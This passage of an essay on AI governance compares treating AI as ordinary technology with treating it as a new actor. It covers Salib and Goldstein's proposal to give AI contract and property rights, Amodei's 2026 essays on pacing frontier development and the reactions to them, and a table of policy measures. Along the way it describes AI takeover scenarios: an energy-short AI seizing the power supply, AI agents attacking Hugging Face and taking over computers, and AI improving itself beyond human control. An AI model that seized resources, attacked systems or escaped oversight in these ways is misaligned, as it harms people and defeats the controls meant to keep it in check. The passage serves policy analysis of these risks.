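Threatening to punish the AI would add little, because it already expects people to shut it down. Promising never to shut it down isn't credible, since people might withdraw the promise as AI became more capable. A court couldn't enforce a contract between people and AI not to destroy each other, because nobody would be left to bring the lawsuit. Salib and Goldstein therefore propose that AI should be able to make ordinary contracts, own property and sue for harm, as corporations can. People might trade computing power to an AI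 for a cancer cure, and a war would end such trades.

Suppose trade is worth an extra 4 to each side as long as both keep the peace. Peace is then worth 7 to each side, more than the 5 from a surprise attack. Trade has to be worth more than 2 to each side to make peace better than a surprise attack. But a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, so in this example the two sides also need some trust.

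The payoffs could change as AI improves, because a surprise attack might become easier and human work less valuable. Salib and Goldstein accept that trade would fail if AI and people needed the same scarce resource. An AI short of chips might pay people to do work that would otherwise use its computing power. But if it were short of energy, it would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

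They would also deny AI any right to copy itself without oversight, to improve itself or to keep its affairs fully private. An AI with its own goals might want these things, so people would still have to be strong enough to enforce the limits. The proposal therefore suits a period when neither side can easily defeat the other.

Giving AI property rights carries a further danger. In Korinek's model, the economy supports fewer people as machines own more of the land and energy, so AI could displace people by lawfully buying these resources. If AI has no goals of its own, it gains nothing from owning property, but the company behind it might use the AI's ownership to avoid blame.

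### The 2026 proposals to slow down

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which called for slower progress on the most capable AI models. He argued that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, a process that could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. He was also alarmed by the attack on Hugging Face, and feared that within 6–12 months a similar group of agents could take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

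He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments seek a wider agreement that includes authoritarian states. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were so weak that researchers could learn little about the dangers from them. He argued that even an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

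Amodei's reasons don't rely on comparing AI to a species, and he hopes AI will be "the latest in a long line of technological miracles". But AI that builds its successors and agents that form their own groups are two developments that would make the new-species comparison fit better. His remedies come from the regulation of technology. He compares the evaluators to bank supervisors, and The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that in June he used aircraft inspection as a model. Anthropic's proposals that month also included investment in society's ability to withstand biological and cyber attacks, much as Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

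In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) added an outline for legislation covering risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and limits on the pace of the frontier. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop its successor. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself, with an exception for safety work, and has put off training its next model for at least six weeks. If a company could otherwise produce a new generation every four months, a 90-day wait would extend that interval to about seven months at most. The interval could be shorter because people and older models could keep working during the wait.

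Kapoor and Narayanan want stronger justification for measures that restrict people before any harm has occurred, burden companies instead of the attackers who misuse their products, or bypass normal lawmaking. Amodei's waiting period is precautionary, but Congress would have to pass it as an ordinary law. The objection to burdening companies instead of attackers is also weaker when a company's own AI agents carry out the attack.

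Some critics want much more. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) describes a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced development until comprehensive federal rules are in place. Casar's stated reason is that such AI would be "too powerful for humans to control". Two researchers at the AI Futures Project objected that nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become, so official approval might only make a dangerous model look safe. Amodei rejects a pause because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build AI safely. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replied that Amodei had not explained that last belief.

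Others think Amodei's plan goes too far. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to preserve an American monopoly. Trump's reason assumes that the winner would control the AI, but the Tlaxcalans' alliance with Cortés shows that such an assumption can fail. The startup founder Brivael Le Pogam objected that the plan puts no check on regulators, and that large companies would write rules that shut out smaller ones.

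In India, the main worry is missing AI's benefits. Ravi Venkatesan, who runs a research institute there, said in CNA's *‘Neither feasible nor desirable’* that for most Indian workers "the risk is too little diffusion, not too much". This conflicts with Amodei's plan less than it seems, because a country can adopt existing AI quickly while the leading companies take longer to build more capable systems.

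Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's call, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new abilities from the public. Withholding them would reduce misuse by customers, but it would not have stopped OpenAI's own test agents from attacking Hugging Face.

### Measures that suit both views

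Some measures are worth taking under either view. According to a machine-written summary, *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor 2025), the joint statement by the two camps, lists several, including keeping AI from running critical systems on its own, requiring openness and independent audits, and preventing AI from improving itself without monitoring. The table compares these with measures on which the two camps disagree.

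| Measure | If AI is a technology | If AI is a new actor |
|---|---|---|
| Screening DNA orders and tracking dangerous materials | Helps against human attackers | Helps, if people can check orders without AI |
| Audits, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers | Helps companies and regulators find and fix faults | May reveal unwanted goals early |
| Keeping AI from running critical systems alone | Limits accidents | Limits AI's power |
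| A short wait before new models help build others | Delays some benefits but gives defenders time | Helps, but may be too short |
| Releasing powerful models openly | Spreads defences and competition | Harms, because nobody can recall them |
| Limiting powerful AI to a few companies | Harms, by concentrating power | Leaves fewer systems to watch |
| Contract and property rights for AI | Little use, and may help companies avoid blame | May make peace pay, but lets AI accumulate resources |
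| A permanent ban on superintelligence | Gives up large benefits | Prevents the newcomer's arrival, if every country complies |

Of the measures that suit both views, the short wait is the hardest to judge, because it would do real harm if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. A three-month delay in AI research could delay some medical treatments by three months. Amodei, who wants the delay, has written that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.
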